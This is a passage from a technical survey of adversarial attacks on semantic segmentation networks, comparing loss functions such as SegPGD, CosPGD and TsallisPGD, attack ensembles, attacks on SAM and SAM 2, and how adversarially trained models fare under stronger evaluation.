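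L = (t/T) · L_ex + (1 − t/T) · L_in

where L_ex rises as the features move away from the clean ones and L_in rises as similar positions drift apart. The attack thus begins with the second aim and gradually turns to the first. In their tests the second aim was weak by itself, and a fixed half-and-half mixture was no better than the first aim alone, so the schedule matters.

On Cityscapes at ε = 8, with 20 steps, FSPGD transferred far better than ordinary PGD. SegFormer and Mask2Former in this table are transformers, and the others are convolutional networks:

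| From → to | Clean | PGD | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) → PSPNet (ResNet-101) | 65.65 | 18.80 | 5.12 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) → SegFormer | 60.58 | 48.92 | 41.30 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) → Mask2Former | 68.24 | 59.66 | 47.30 |
| SegFormer → PSPNet (ResNet-50) | 64.62 | 29.94 | 10.09 |
| SegFormer → Mask2Former | 68.24 | 48.43 | 39.92 |

The transformers' scores drop much less than those of the convolutional networks, even when the perturbation comes from another transformer. Cityscapes networks can be very sensitive to plain noise, so noise alone may again partly explain the convolutional networks' low scores.

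On Pascal VOC, an attack's success on its source network did not reliably predict how well it transferred. RP-PGD cut the score of its source, a PSPNet with ResNet-50, to 0.38% but left the ResNet-101 version at 63.80%. PGD was weaker on the source, at 7.72%, but transferred better, at 54.73%. FSPGD left the two networks at 3.39% and 22.24%. Park and colleagues did not compare FSPGD with dynamic scaling, for which Gu and colleagues had reported 18.57% when transferring from PSPNet with ResNet-50 to DeepLabv3 with ResNet-101. FSPGD reached 16.84% on the same pair, though the two groups used different copies of the networks. FSPGD needs far fewer steps, but it isn't clear that it transfers much better.

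### Attacking with labels alone

An attacker who can send images to the target and see the resulting label maps doesn't need a substitute network. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 1,000 such queries per image. Its attack has no budget ε, so the results are not comparable with those at ε = 8. It changes a few per cent of the pixels and sets each of their three colour values to 0 or 255, which produces specks of pure colour.

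The first query returns the label map of the clean image, which the attack uses to divide the image by predicted class. For each class, a small network that learns by trial and error selects which pixels to change and their new colours. The reward increases for every label that becomes wrong and decreases for every label that returns to its original class. An older scheme rewarded any change of label, so the attack could be rewarded for undoing its own changes. Working class by class stops the search from using all its queries on one large, easy region such as the road.

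On 100 Cityscapes images, Song and colleagues reduced a PSPNet's score from 79.3% to 5.7% by changing 3.5% of the pixels. An older method changed 5.8% of the pixels but only lowered the score to 39.1%, so the number of changed pixels doesn't explain the drop. The transformers again held up better. SegFormer fell from 80.2% to 34.1%, and SETR, another transformer, fell from 78.0% to 48.1%.

The attack doesn't use gradients, so masking them is no defence against it. But the attacker must query the target hundreds of times about the same image. That is plausible for an online service that labels uploaded pictures, and much less so for a camera in a moving car, where the scene changes before the second query.

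## Why the average pixel loss makes a weak attack, and what replaced it

Most white-box attacks from 2017 and 2018 raised the average cross-entropy over all pixels, the same quantity that training lowers. Once the model mislabels a pixel, raising that pixel's loss further doesn't help the attacker, but it still raises the average. Since 2022, researchers have built much stronger attacks, mostly by changing each pixel's weight in the loss and leaving the rest of PGD unchanged.

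### Two pixels

Suppose that partway through an untargeted attack, the network still labels one pixel correctly, with a probability of 0.9 for its true class. It already mislabels a second pixel, whose true class has a probability of only 0.01. The attack follows the slope of cross-entropy, which with respect to the true class's score is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. The slope's magnitude is therefore 0.10 at the first pixel and 0.99 at the second, so about 91% of the combined magnitude comes from the pixel that the network already mislabels.

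Both pixels depend on the same colour values, so the imbalance can decide which way a value moves. If raising one value lowers the first pixel's true-class score and raises the second's by the same amount, the total loss changes in proportion to 0.10 − 0.99 = −0.89. The attack therefore lowers the value, which makes the first pixel's correct label harder to change.

Lowering the correct class's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 at a pixel that is already misclassified adds 2.3 to the total loss but changes no label. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.45 at a correctly classified pixel adds only 0.7, yet would flip the label if another class had a probability of 0.5. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem, because there is only one label and the attack succeeds once it flips.

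Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, proved that the imbalance is general. With K classes, the squared length of a pixel's gradient with respect to its class scores lies between

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² and (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both limits rise as p falls, so the pixels that are already most wrong tend to have the most influence.

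Rony and colleagues isolated the effect of the loss by changing only the loss in a 40-step PGD attack. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack mislabelled 99% of the pixels. For one DeepLab network on Pascal VOC, the median budget was 80 levels with cross-entropy and 7 with a margin between class scores. On Cityscapes, the cross-entropy attack failed at every budget for at least half the images, while the margin attack needed a median budget of 18 levels.

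Cross-entropy did far better on the same Cityscapes network when the attack had a target map, with a median of 3.5 levels. In a targeted attack, the slope on the target class's score is 1 minus that class's probability, so it shrinks as a pixel approaches its target. The target map was also a plausible street layout, which may have made the task easier, but the flaw still seems to affect mainly untargeted attacks.

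### SegPGD

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, tracked the loss during PGD attacks and found that pixels with wrong labels soon supplied most of it. Their attack treats the two groups of pixels separately:

1. Run the network and divide the pixels into those it still labels correctly and those it already gets wrong.
2. Compute λ = (t − 1)/2T, where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps.
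3. Multiply the losses of the correct pixels by 1 − λ and those of the wrong pixels by λ, and add them up.
4. Take an ordinary gradient-sign step and clip the result to the budget.

The loss in step 3 is

L = (1/N) · [(1 − λ) · Σ (losses of correct pixels) + λ · Σ (losses of wrong pixels)]

In a 100-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last. The attack therefore starts by using only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting both groups almost equally.

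A one-step attack has t = T = 1, so λ = 0 and the attack uses only the pixels the model classifies correctly. One sentence in the paper gives λ = 1 for this case, which would mean attacking only the pixels that are already misclassified. That must be a mistake, because the paper's formula and its other descriptions of the one-step attack all imply λ = 0.

The one-step version shows how much influence a few pixels can have. On a clean image, it differs from FGSM only by leaving out the pixels that the network already gets wrong. It lowered mIoU by 5 to 6 points more than FGSM did on four normally trained networks, and by 1 to 3 points more on four adversarially trained ones.

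### Why fooled pixels still matter

In 2017, DAG attacked only the pixels that were still correct, which is roughly the same as keeping λ at 0 for the whole attack. This seems simpler, but later changes to the image still affect the pixels left out of the loss and could make them correct again.

A third pixel, which the attack has only just fooled, has a probability of 0.48 for its true class and 0.50 for a wrong one. The loss now excludes it. If the next step happens to raise its true-class score by 0.1 relative to the wrong one, the ratio of the true-class probability to the wrong one rises from 0.96 to 1.06 and the correct label returns. The pixel re-enters the loss and the attack flips it again, but that step may return other pixels to their correct labels.

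Gu and colleagues tried keeping λ at 0, keeping it at several other constant values, and raising it towards 0.5 on a linear, logarithmic or exponential schedule. The rising schedules worked best, and the shape of the rise mattered little.

Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, used a safety margin instead. They dropped a pixel only when the network assigned a wrong label a probability of at least 75%, since a less confident mistake could easily flip back to the correct label. Metzen and colleagues had used the same cut-off in their targeted attacks.

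Maag and Fischer also give more weight to uncertain pixels, because they expect these to be the easiest to flip. The weight is e raised to the entropy of the pixel's class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. A pixel with one certain class has a weight of 1, and a pixel split equally between two classes has a weight of 2. Maag and Fischer tried three other measures of uncertainty, and all four gave nearly the same results.

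SegPGD's remedy weakens as the attack runs. In the two-pixel example, the correctly classified pixel has a pull of (1 − λ) · 0.10 and the badly misclassified one has a pull of λ · 0.99. These are equal at λ = 0.092, which the attack reaches after only 18% of its steps. After that, the misclassified pixel again has the stronger pull, though never as strong as under plain cross-entropy.

### Smooth weights

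Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, criticise both the fading and the hard split. A pixel whose true-class probability slips from 0.51 to 0.49 may barely have changed, but in SegPGD its weight can jump from 1 to 0. They replace the split with a weight that varies continuously:

L = Σᵢ cos(pᵢ, eᵢ) · (cross-entropy at pixel i)

Here pᵢ is the list of class probabilities at pixel i after softmax, and eᵢ is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The cosine equals the true class's probability divided by the length of pᵢ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If one other class has all the remaining probability, the weights of the two example pixels are 0.994 and 0.010. These weights reduce their pulls from 0.10 and 0.99 to 0.099 and 0.010.

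Those figures treat the weight as constant within each step. Differentiating the whole product, weight included, would be counterproductive at badly fooled pixels. The product tends to zero as the true class's probability does, so the attack could increase the product at such a pixel by partly restoring that probability.

In Agnihotri and colleagues' measurements, CosPGD's gradient changed direction less often from step to step than those of PGD and SegPGD. After 100 steps, CosPGD had reduced a DeepLabv3 on Pascal VOC to close to 0% mIoU, against 2.69% for SegPGD and 6.79% for PGD. Smoother progress also helps in tests with few steps. Under SegPGD, a PSPNet appeared more robust than the DeepLabv3 after three steps, but the order reversed from five steps onwards. CosPGD already produced that later order after three steps.

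In one of their example images, the older attacks, PGD and SegPGD, changed most of the label map to a single class. That class was present in the picture, so its region stayed correct. CosPGD changed that region to a different class.

Croce and colleagues obtain a smooth weighting from the loss itself. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are by comparing each with their average:

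JS(p, e) = ½ · KL(p, m) + ½ · KL(e, m), with m = (p + e)/2

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Unlike cross-entropy, the JS divergence has an upper limit, which is ln 2, or about 0.69. The size of its slope on the true class's score is

½ · p · (1 − p) · ln((1 + p)/p)

which gives 0.034 for the first example pixel and 0.023 for the second. As p approaches zero the slope vanishes, so a thoroughly fooled pixel drops out of the attack gradually. In classification this would be a defect for a training loss, because a very confident mistake would produce almost no gradient to correct it. Croce and colleagues tried their attack losses for adversarial training and found no advantage over cross-entropy.

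### Masks, class balance and a shrinking budget

Croce and colleagues' second loss, masked cross-entropy, leaves out every pixel with a wrong label:

L = (1/N) · Σ (cross-entropy of the pixels that are still correct)

This is SegPGD with λ fixed at 0, an option Gu and colleagues had rejected. Yet it gave the lowest pixel accuracy of five single attacks in 11 of 18 combinations of network and budget.

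Step size may explain part of the contradiction. Gu and colleagues took steps of about 2.5 levels within a budget of 8, large enough to keep flipping pixels back and forth. Croce and colleagues used APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size to its progress, and applied the mask only when computing the gradient. APGD measures progress by the loss, and a masked loss can fall just because the attack has fooled another pixel.

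How well the masked loss works also depends on the budget. Croce and colleagues conjecture that a large budget moves most fooled pixels far from the point where they would flip back, so the attack can safely ignore them, while a small budget leaves many close to that point. Their results fit this conjecture. On one adversarially trained network, the masked loss left pixel accuracy half a point higher than the JS loss did at ε = 4, but 7 points lower at ε = 12.

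The third loss aims at mIoU, which depends on the pixel counts of the whole test set. Croce and colleagues use an upper limit that they can split by image:

IoU = TP/(TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP/(TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the share of a class's pixels that the network labels correctly. When this share is averaged over K classes, each correct pixel contributes 1/(K · N_class), where N_class is the number of pixels in its class. The attack therefore divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the size of its class, counted on the training images to avoid using information from the test set. With 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel counts nine times as much as each road pixel. This balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five attacks in 15 of the 18 settings.

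Croce and colleagues also changed how the attack searches for a perturbation. Their attacks sometimes stalled at a given budget, even though a larger budget would reduce accuracy to zero, so the gradient was evidently informative. They therefore start with a budget above the target and shrink it. For ε = 8, a 300-step attack runs 90 steps at 16 levels, 90 at 12 and 120 at 8, and clips the perturbation to the new budget after each reduction. In almost every case, this beat both 300 steps at a constant budget and three separate runs of 100 steps.

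### TsallisPGD

Matyasko and colleagues replaced the choice between weightings with a single adjustable number, q. Their attack, TsallisPGD, was published in May 2026 and uses the Tsallis cross-entropy:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q))/(1 − q)

At q = 0 this is simply 1 − p, and as q approaches 1 it becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its slope is the slope of cross-entropy multiplied by p^(1−q), so the pull on the true class's score is

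p^(1−q) · (1 − p)

At q = 0 the weight is p, so the example pixels have pulls of 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The pixel that is still correct now has about nine times the influence of the misclassified one. At q = −2 the weight is p³, and the misclassified pixel's pull shrinks to about 0.000001.

| Loss | Still correct (p = 0.9) | Already wrong (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.99 |
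| SegPGD, first step | 0.10 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| CosPGD | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| JS divergence | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.073 | 0.000001 |

A gradient-sign step depends only on the proportions within a row. All the losses in the table work by reducing the misclassified pixel's weight in the gradient, and none increases the weight of the correctly classified pixel.

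The pull is strongest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2, 0.5 for q = 0 and 0 for q = 1. A pixel at 0.999 has a pull of only about 0.001 whatever q is, so it has little effect on the attack until changes aimed at other pixels lower its confidence. Matyasko and colleagues nevertheless describe low values of q as a focus on confident pixels.

No single q was best everywhere. On the adversarially trained networks for Pascal VOC and ADE20K, the q that gave the lowest pixel accuracy fell from 0.5 at ε = 4 to 0 at ε = 8 and −1 at ε = 12. A lower q comes closer to ignoring fooled pixels, so its better results at larger budgets support Croce and colleagues' conjecture. The Cityscapes network, tested at budgets of one level or less, didn't follow this pattern.

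TsallisPGD therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. Matyasko and colleagues chose this range from six candidates on separate validation images, then used it for every test. Like SegPGD, the attack focuses first on the pixels that are still correct and later on all of them, but it makes this shift much later. The two example pixels have equal pulls at q = 0.49, which TsallisPGD reaches after 83% of the steps, whereas SegPGD gives them equal pulls after 18%.

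### EroSeg

EroSeg starts from uncertain pixels and works outwards. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, published in January, begin with correct pixels whose confidence is below 0.8. At step t the threshold rises to

τ = 1 − 0.2 · e^(−0.8t)

Flipping the weakest pixels is meant to remove context that supports the labels of their more confident neighbours. The attack also weights object pixels at 0.7 and background pixels at 0.3.

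The threshold rises too fast for the outward spread to last long. It is 0.91 after one step, 0.98 after three and above 0.99 after five, so EroSeg is then close to a masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects. On Pascal VOC, it brought mIoU below 3% within 10 steps and outperformed PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and RP-PGD at every step count tested, up to 50. Song and colleagues did not compare it with the masked, JS or Tsallis losses, so it is unclear how it ranks among the strongest attacks.

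### Searching for the smallest perturbation

ALMA prox, by Rony and colleagues, turns the problem around. Instead of fixing ε and counting wrong labels, it fixes the share of wrong labels at 99% and looks for the smallest ε that achieves it. Each pixel has its own constraint, d ≤ 0, where

d = (score of the true class − highest other score)/(highest score − third-highest score)

The value is positive while the label is correct and negative once it is wrong. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by ten changes nothing, so a network can't weaken the attack just by being more confident. A full-size Cityscapes image has about two million of these constraints, and the attack handles them as follows:

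1. Each pixel has a penalty with its own multiplier. The multiplier grows while the pixel remains correct and shrinks after it flips, so stubborn pixels gradually gain weight.
2. The attack gives up on the most stubborn pixels, at first none and by the end 1% of them. Otherwise their multipliers would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation.
3. A common factor scales all the constraints. It rises while fewer than 99% of the pixels are wrong and falls once the attack has reached that share.
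4. After each gradient step on the penalties, a separate "proximal" step makes the perturbation smaller.

The last step is needed because ε depends only on the largest change to any colour value. Ordinary gradient descent on ε would usually reduce just one of six million values at a time. The proximal step instead caps every change at the same limit β, which it chooses to minimise half the squared distance that the perturbation moves plus a constant times β. For example, if the changes are 3, 2.5 and 1 and the constant is 1.5, the best β is 2, and the changes become 2, 2 and 1.

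This is why ALMA prox finds much smaller perturbations than DAG, although Rony and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbed images are not valid 8-bit images. The search is also slow, taking about 24 hours to attack the 500 Cityscapes validation images on the largest network, with 500 steps per image.

ALMA prox loses its advantage on networks that resist attack. Croce and colleagues tested attacks on 160 Pascal VOC images and counted an attack as failing on an image if it didn't mislabel almost all of the pixels. On a normally trained network, ALMA prox did about as well as APGD with the masked loss. On an adversarially trained network, with a perturbation budget of 32 levels, ALMA prox failed on 77% of the images, while APGD failed on none.

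### How the attacks rank

Early comparisons did not separate the effect of the loss from that of the search method. Croce and colleagues ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD, but ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. They also had to reimplement both rival attacks, which had no published code, and their formula for CosPGD uses a sigmoid, which squashes each class score separately, instead of softmax.

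Matyasko and colleagues tested every loss with the same 300-step search, which used APGD and the shrinking budget. With this search, CosPGD reduced pixel accuracy to 34.6% at ε = 12, compared with 56.6% under the old search on what appears to be the same adversarially trained network. Plain cross-entropy with the new search reduced accuracy to 53.1%, making it a stronger attack than CosPGD with the old search.

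Their test covers seven networks at three budgets each, or 21 settings. The table gives each attack's average rank, where 1 is the strongest:

| Attack | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 |
| JS divergence | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 |

TsallisPGD was best or tied for best in 16 of the 21 settings for accuracy and 13 for mIoU. It never beat the runner-up by more than 0.8 points of accuracy, and in many settings the gap was 0.1 or zero, but it beat plain cross-entropy by up to 22 points. Replacing the average pixel loss therefore matters much more than which of the best replacements is used. In eight of the settings, the perturbation budget was less than one colour level.

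The comparison leaves out the balanced masked loss, the one designed for mIoU. Croce and colleagues had tested it on what seem to be the same three adversarially trained networks. In seven of those nine settings, the mIoU they report for it is lower than TsallisPGD's. An evaluator who cares about mIoU should probably include this loss.

### Why several attacks beat the best one

A real attacker may try several attacks on each image and keep the most damaging result, so an evaluator can do the same. Suppose one attack leaves two images with 10% and 50% of their pixels correctly classified, and another leaves them with 50% and 10%. Each attack averages 30%, but keeping the lower accuracy for each image brings the average down to 10%. An ensemble chosen this way never does worse than its best member, and it does better whenever different attacks work best on different images.

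The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) of Croce and colleagues runs three attacks of 300 steps each, using the masked, balanced masked and JS losses. To minimize pixel accuracy, it keeps the attack that gives the lowest accuracy on each image. This doesn't work for mIoU, because changing the attack on one image alters the pooled counts for whole classes. Instead, SEA starts with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU, then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It repeats this until nothing improves, usually after 5 to 10 rounds. The switching takes almost no computation because it only needs the stored pixel counts.

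A weaker attack can still lower accuracy when combined with a stronger one. On the adversarially trained Pascal VOC network at ε = 12, the masked loss left 31.5% accuracy and the JS loss 38.6%, but taking the better of the two attacks on each image left 29.4%. Adding the balanced loss brought this to 28.1%. Matyasko and colleagues saw the same effect within their family of losses, where the best combination of fixed q values beat every individual q value in all nine settings.

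SEA's published accuracy figures are also 0.1 to 2.6 points lower than TsallisPGD's on all three adversarially trained networks that the two studies appear to share. SEA takes three times as many steps, and making any three attempts would produce some of its gain. But running each loss for longer would hardly have helped, since going from 300 to 500 steps lowered SEA's scores by only about 0.1 points.

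Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, went further and ran ten attacks on every image. They used four losses from SEA, ALMA prox, another minimum-perturbation attack and DAG with two step sizes, clipping any perturbation that exceeded the budget of 8 levels. They added two attacks of their own, which replace the gradient-sign step with Adam, an optimiser common in training. One raises plain cross-entropy, and the other lowers the cosine similarity between the network's whole grid of class scores and the correct label map.

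No attack worked best on every network, and different networks were often vulnerable to different attacks. An evaluator therefore can't use a ranking averaged over many networks to determine which attack will work best on a new network.

All ten attacks and every member of SEA need gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA may therefore overestimate the robustness of a network that masks its gradient. AutoAttack, the standard ensemble for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack for such cases, but Croce and colleagues left developing an efficient equivalent for segmentation to later work.

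## What stronger attacks did to standard, newer and adversarially trained models

An ordinary PSPNet has an mIoU of 68.6% on Cityscapes street scenes. Matyasko and colleagues attacked it with TsallisPGD, which cut the score to 5.6% at a budget of a quarter of one colour level, 0.1% at half a level and 0.0% at one level. Pixel accuracy fell from 95.3% to 7.2% at a quarter of a level. The mIoU of a PSPNet for Pascal VOC fell to 12.9%, 1.7% and 0.1% at the same three budgets.

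An attacker therefore needs a perturbation of only about one level, the smallest that an 8-bit image file can store, although rounding to whole levels would weaken the attack somewhat.

### The 2018 ranking at these budgets

In the 2018 comparison, FGSM at a quarter of a level left every Cityscapes network with at least 74% of its clean mIoU. TsallisPGD left the PSPNet with 8% of its clean mIoU. The two studies used different copies of the network and prepared the images differently, but most of the gap is probably due to the difference in attacks.

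Halmosi and colleagues ran their ten attacks on normally trained versions of PSPNet, DeepLabv3 and UPerNet, a newer architecture that combines features from several scales. At ε = 8, the usual budget, pixel accuracy was 0.00% in every case, so the models could not be ranked. The 2018 scores at this budget, which ran from 7.8% to 15.5% for the networks with a ResNet backbone, therefore mostly reflected how much each network hindered a weak attack.

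On Cityscapes, PSPNet and the DeepLab network that Rony and colleagues attacked both collapse under perturbations well below one level, so ranking the two by the smallest perturbation that breaks them would depend on fractions of a level. The old ranking may be somewhat informative about attackers who can't compute good gradients, but it is no reason to prefer one architecture to another against an attacker who has the weights.

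### Transformers and other newer designs

The largest comparison so far is *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), from the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. It covers 76 trained segmentation models, from the U-Net of 2015 to transformers and large convolutional networks of 2022 and 2023. The researchers attacked each model with 20 steps each of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD and recorded its lowest mIoU. At ε = 8 almost all the models failed completely, and CosPGD by itself brought nearly every score close to zero. The researchers call this budget too strong for studying how robustness relates to anything else.

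The score that made Mask2Former, a transformer, seem a partial exception comes from plain PGD alone, while most other models also had to withstand two stronger attacks, SegPGD and CosPGD. The researchers couldn't run those two on Mask2Former because it predicts whole masks and assigns a class to each, and its code provides no separate loss for each pixel.

The researchers then tried 40 steps of PGD at ε = 2 on ADE20K. Mask2Former fell to 0.35% mIoU and a small SegFormer to 3.8%. They concluded that Mask2Former is "merely harder to attack", but the paper's main text still describes it as more robust than InternImage, a much larger network.

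The models did better when the benchmark limited a perturbation's length, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage kept part of their scores, and models with higher clean scores tended to keep more. But these perturbations were much smaller than those in the other test. With 20 steps of size 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, a perturbation can't become longer than 2. Spread evenly over a 512 × 512 colour image, that is about 0.6 levels per colour value, compared with up to 8 in the other test. Since a quarter of a level is enough to break a PSPNet, a stronger attack with the same limit would probably lower these models' scores much further.

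Transformer backbones had a clear advantage on images with noise, blur or simulated bad weather. This result needs some care, because InternImage, one of the best performers, is built from a flexible kind of convolution but the benchmark counts it as a transformer. Resistance to bad weather also predicted little about resistance to attack. A model could be among the best on snow and fog and still score close to zero under CosPGD.

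Larger models were only moderately more robust. Similarly, in 2018, the small E-Net kept about as large a share of its score under attack as a network hundreds of times its size.

### Models that segment whatever the user points at

Unlike the networks above, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) takes a click or a box from the user and outlines the object there without naming its class. Its successor, SAM 2, also follows the object through a video. Researchers score both by the average overlap between predicted and true masks, which they also call mIoU.

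Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, wanted one perturbation that would work for both kinds of prompt, because attacks built for points often fail on boxes. SAM first turns the image into a stack of feature maps. The researchers set each map to zero in turn, measured how much the mask changed, and kept the maps that ranked in the top five for both prompts. Their attack pushes those maps towards the negative of their normal values. It counts as successful only if the new mask overlaps the original by less than 50% with a point and also with a box. The table shows the share of successful attacks on photographs from Pascal VOC and from SA-1B, the dataset SAM was trained on:

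| Model and dataset | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, Pascal VOC | 6.2% | 30.3% | 62.9% |
| SAM 2, Pascal VOC | 2.2% | 18.7% | 34.4% |
| SAM, SA-1B | 20.4% | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| SAM 2, SA-1B | 12.0% | 19.1% | 36.9% |

These models look sturdy next to a PSPNet that fails at one level, but the attack on them took only 20 steps and targeted a few internal features instead of the mask itself. A universal perturbation called DarkSAM does far more damage to SAM. It removed 98% of SAM's mIoU at ε = 10 in tests reported in *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

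The same method removed only 22% of SAM 2's. Zhou, Hu and colleagues trace the difference to how SAM 2 handles video. The user gives a prompt on the first frame only. SAM 2 stores it, together with features from recent frames, and uses both to label the next frame. Altering a single frame in the middle of a video did little because the stored frames still showed the object correctly, but altering the stored frames as well did noticeable harm.

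Their own attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame. It pushes object pixels towards the background, moves each frame's features away from the clean ones, and makes neighbouring frames look unlike each other, so that the memory misleads the model. To avoid depending on a particular prompt, it divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. SAM 2 averages more than 76% mIoU on clean images and videos. These are the scores of its smallest version on three video datasets, with point prompts and ε = 10:

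| Universal attack | YouTube-VOS | DAVIS | MOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkSAM | 67.5 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| UAPGD | 42.6 | 53.6 | 50.8 |
| Zhou, Hu and colleagues | 37.0 | 42.5 | 33.7 |

On YouTube-VOS, UAPGD, an older universal attack based on PGD and not designed for SAM, came within six points of the specialised attack. DarkSAM's failure there is therefore due more to DarkSAM's own weaknesses than to SAM 2's robustness.

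The new attack is probably well short of the worst case too. Zhou, Hu and colleagues also computed separate perturbations for individual images at ε = 8, and these left the same model with an average of 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for the universal perturbation at ε = 10. Perturbations computed for a specific image should do much more damage than a universal one, as the earlier tests on FCN-8 showed. The slightly smaller budget can hardly explain why they did less here, so a better search would probably lower SAM 2's scores further.

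No design in these tests has held up at ε = 8 without special training. SAM 2 has the best scores, but it has also faced the weakest attacks.

### Training on attacked images

The most successful defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, which attacks the network while it learns. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

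where E is the average over the training images and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Each update takes three steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run a short PGD attack on them, using the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

Each attack step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training update, so training against a 3-step attack takes roughly four times as much compute as ordinary training. This is why researchers use shorter attacks for training than for testing.

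The main adversarial training methods for segmentation differ in the attack, the share of attacked images and the starting point. DDC-AT, by Xu, Zhao and Jia, sorts pixels into groups during the attack and trains on half clean and half attacked images. SegPGD-AT, by Gu and colleagues, uses the same mix but creates the attacked images with SegPGD, in 3 or 7 steps. PIR-AT, by Croce and colleagues, trains only on attacked images, uses 5 steps of PGD, and starts from a backbone already made robust by adversarial training on ImageNet. It makes sense to learn robust features on ImageNet first because it has more than a million training images, while Pascal VOC has only about 10,000 even in its extended version.

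Matyasko and colleagues tested networks from two of these methods. The table gives mIoU under TsallisPGD. Segmenter is a transformer, and the UPerNets use ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional backbone.

| Network | Training | Dataset | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Normal | Cityscapes | 68.6 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PSPNet | DDC-AT | Cityscapes | 64.7 | 32.8 | 14.1 | 2.1 |
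| PSPNet | Normal | Pascal VOC | 85.9 | 12.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| PSPNet | DDC-AT | Pascal VOC | 76.9 | 33.2 | 10.3 | 1.1 |

| Network | Training | Dataset | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | PIR-AT | Pascal VOC | 75.2 | 64.7 | 39.0 | 9.7 |
| UPerNet | PIR-AT | ADE20K | 31.8 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Segmenter | PIR-AT | ADE20K | 28.6 | 16.5 | 7.6 | 2.0 |

(The clean score of 85.9% looks too high. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists 76.9% for an undefended PSPNet on Pascal VOC, so the attacked scores are a better basis for comparison than the size of the drop.)

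DDC-AT does help somewhat. On Pascal VOC, the DDC-AT network scores about as well under perturbations of half a level as the normal network does at a quarter, so an attacker needs a perturbation roughly twice as large to do the same damage. But the DDC-AT network still fails at 1 level, even though it was trained on perturbations of about 8.

### Half clean images left no robustness

Halmosi and colleagues suspected that something was wrong with the published results because the supposedly robust models were almost as accurate on clean images as normal ones. In image classification, robustness usually costs accuracy. They ran their ten attacks on 22 adversarially trained models at ε = 8. For SegPGD-AT they had to train the models themselves with the original code, because Gu and colleagues had not released theirs. They also trained versions on attacked images only. These are the results for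 PSPNet, in mIoU:

| Training | Attacked share | Pascal VOC, clean | Pascal VOC, attacked | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% | 68.9 | 0.00 | 66.3 | 0.00 |
| DDC-AT | 50% | 67.5 | 0.00 | 63.9 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 50% | 66.7 | 0.06 | 61.9 | 0.04 |
| SegPGD-AT | 50% | 51.6 | 0.02 | 59.7 | 0.01 |
| PGD | 100% | 24.3 | 5.4 | 32.7 | 16.4 |
| SegPGD-AT | 100% | 23.3 | 5.9 | 31.2 | 20.3 |

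The clean scores for DDC-AT are lower than in other papers partly because Halmosi and colleagues ran each image through the network once, whereas the original evaluation combined predictions from overlapping tiles and mirrored copies.

Every model trained on half clean and half adversarial images scored practically zero under stronger attacks. The earlier, higher scores came from attacks with few steps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reproduces a score of 23.0% for the DDC-AT PSPNet on Pascal VOC, measured with 10 steps of CosPGD at ε = 8. TsallisPGD reduced the same model's score to 1.1% with 300 steps at only ε = 1.

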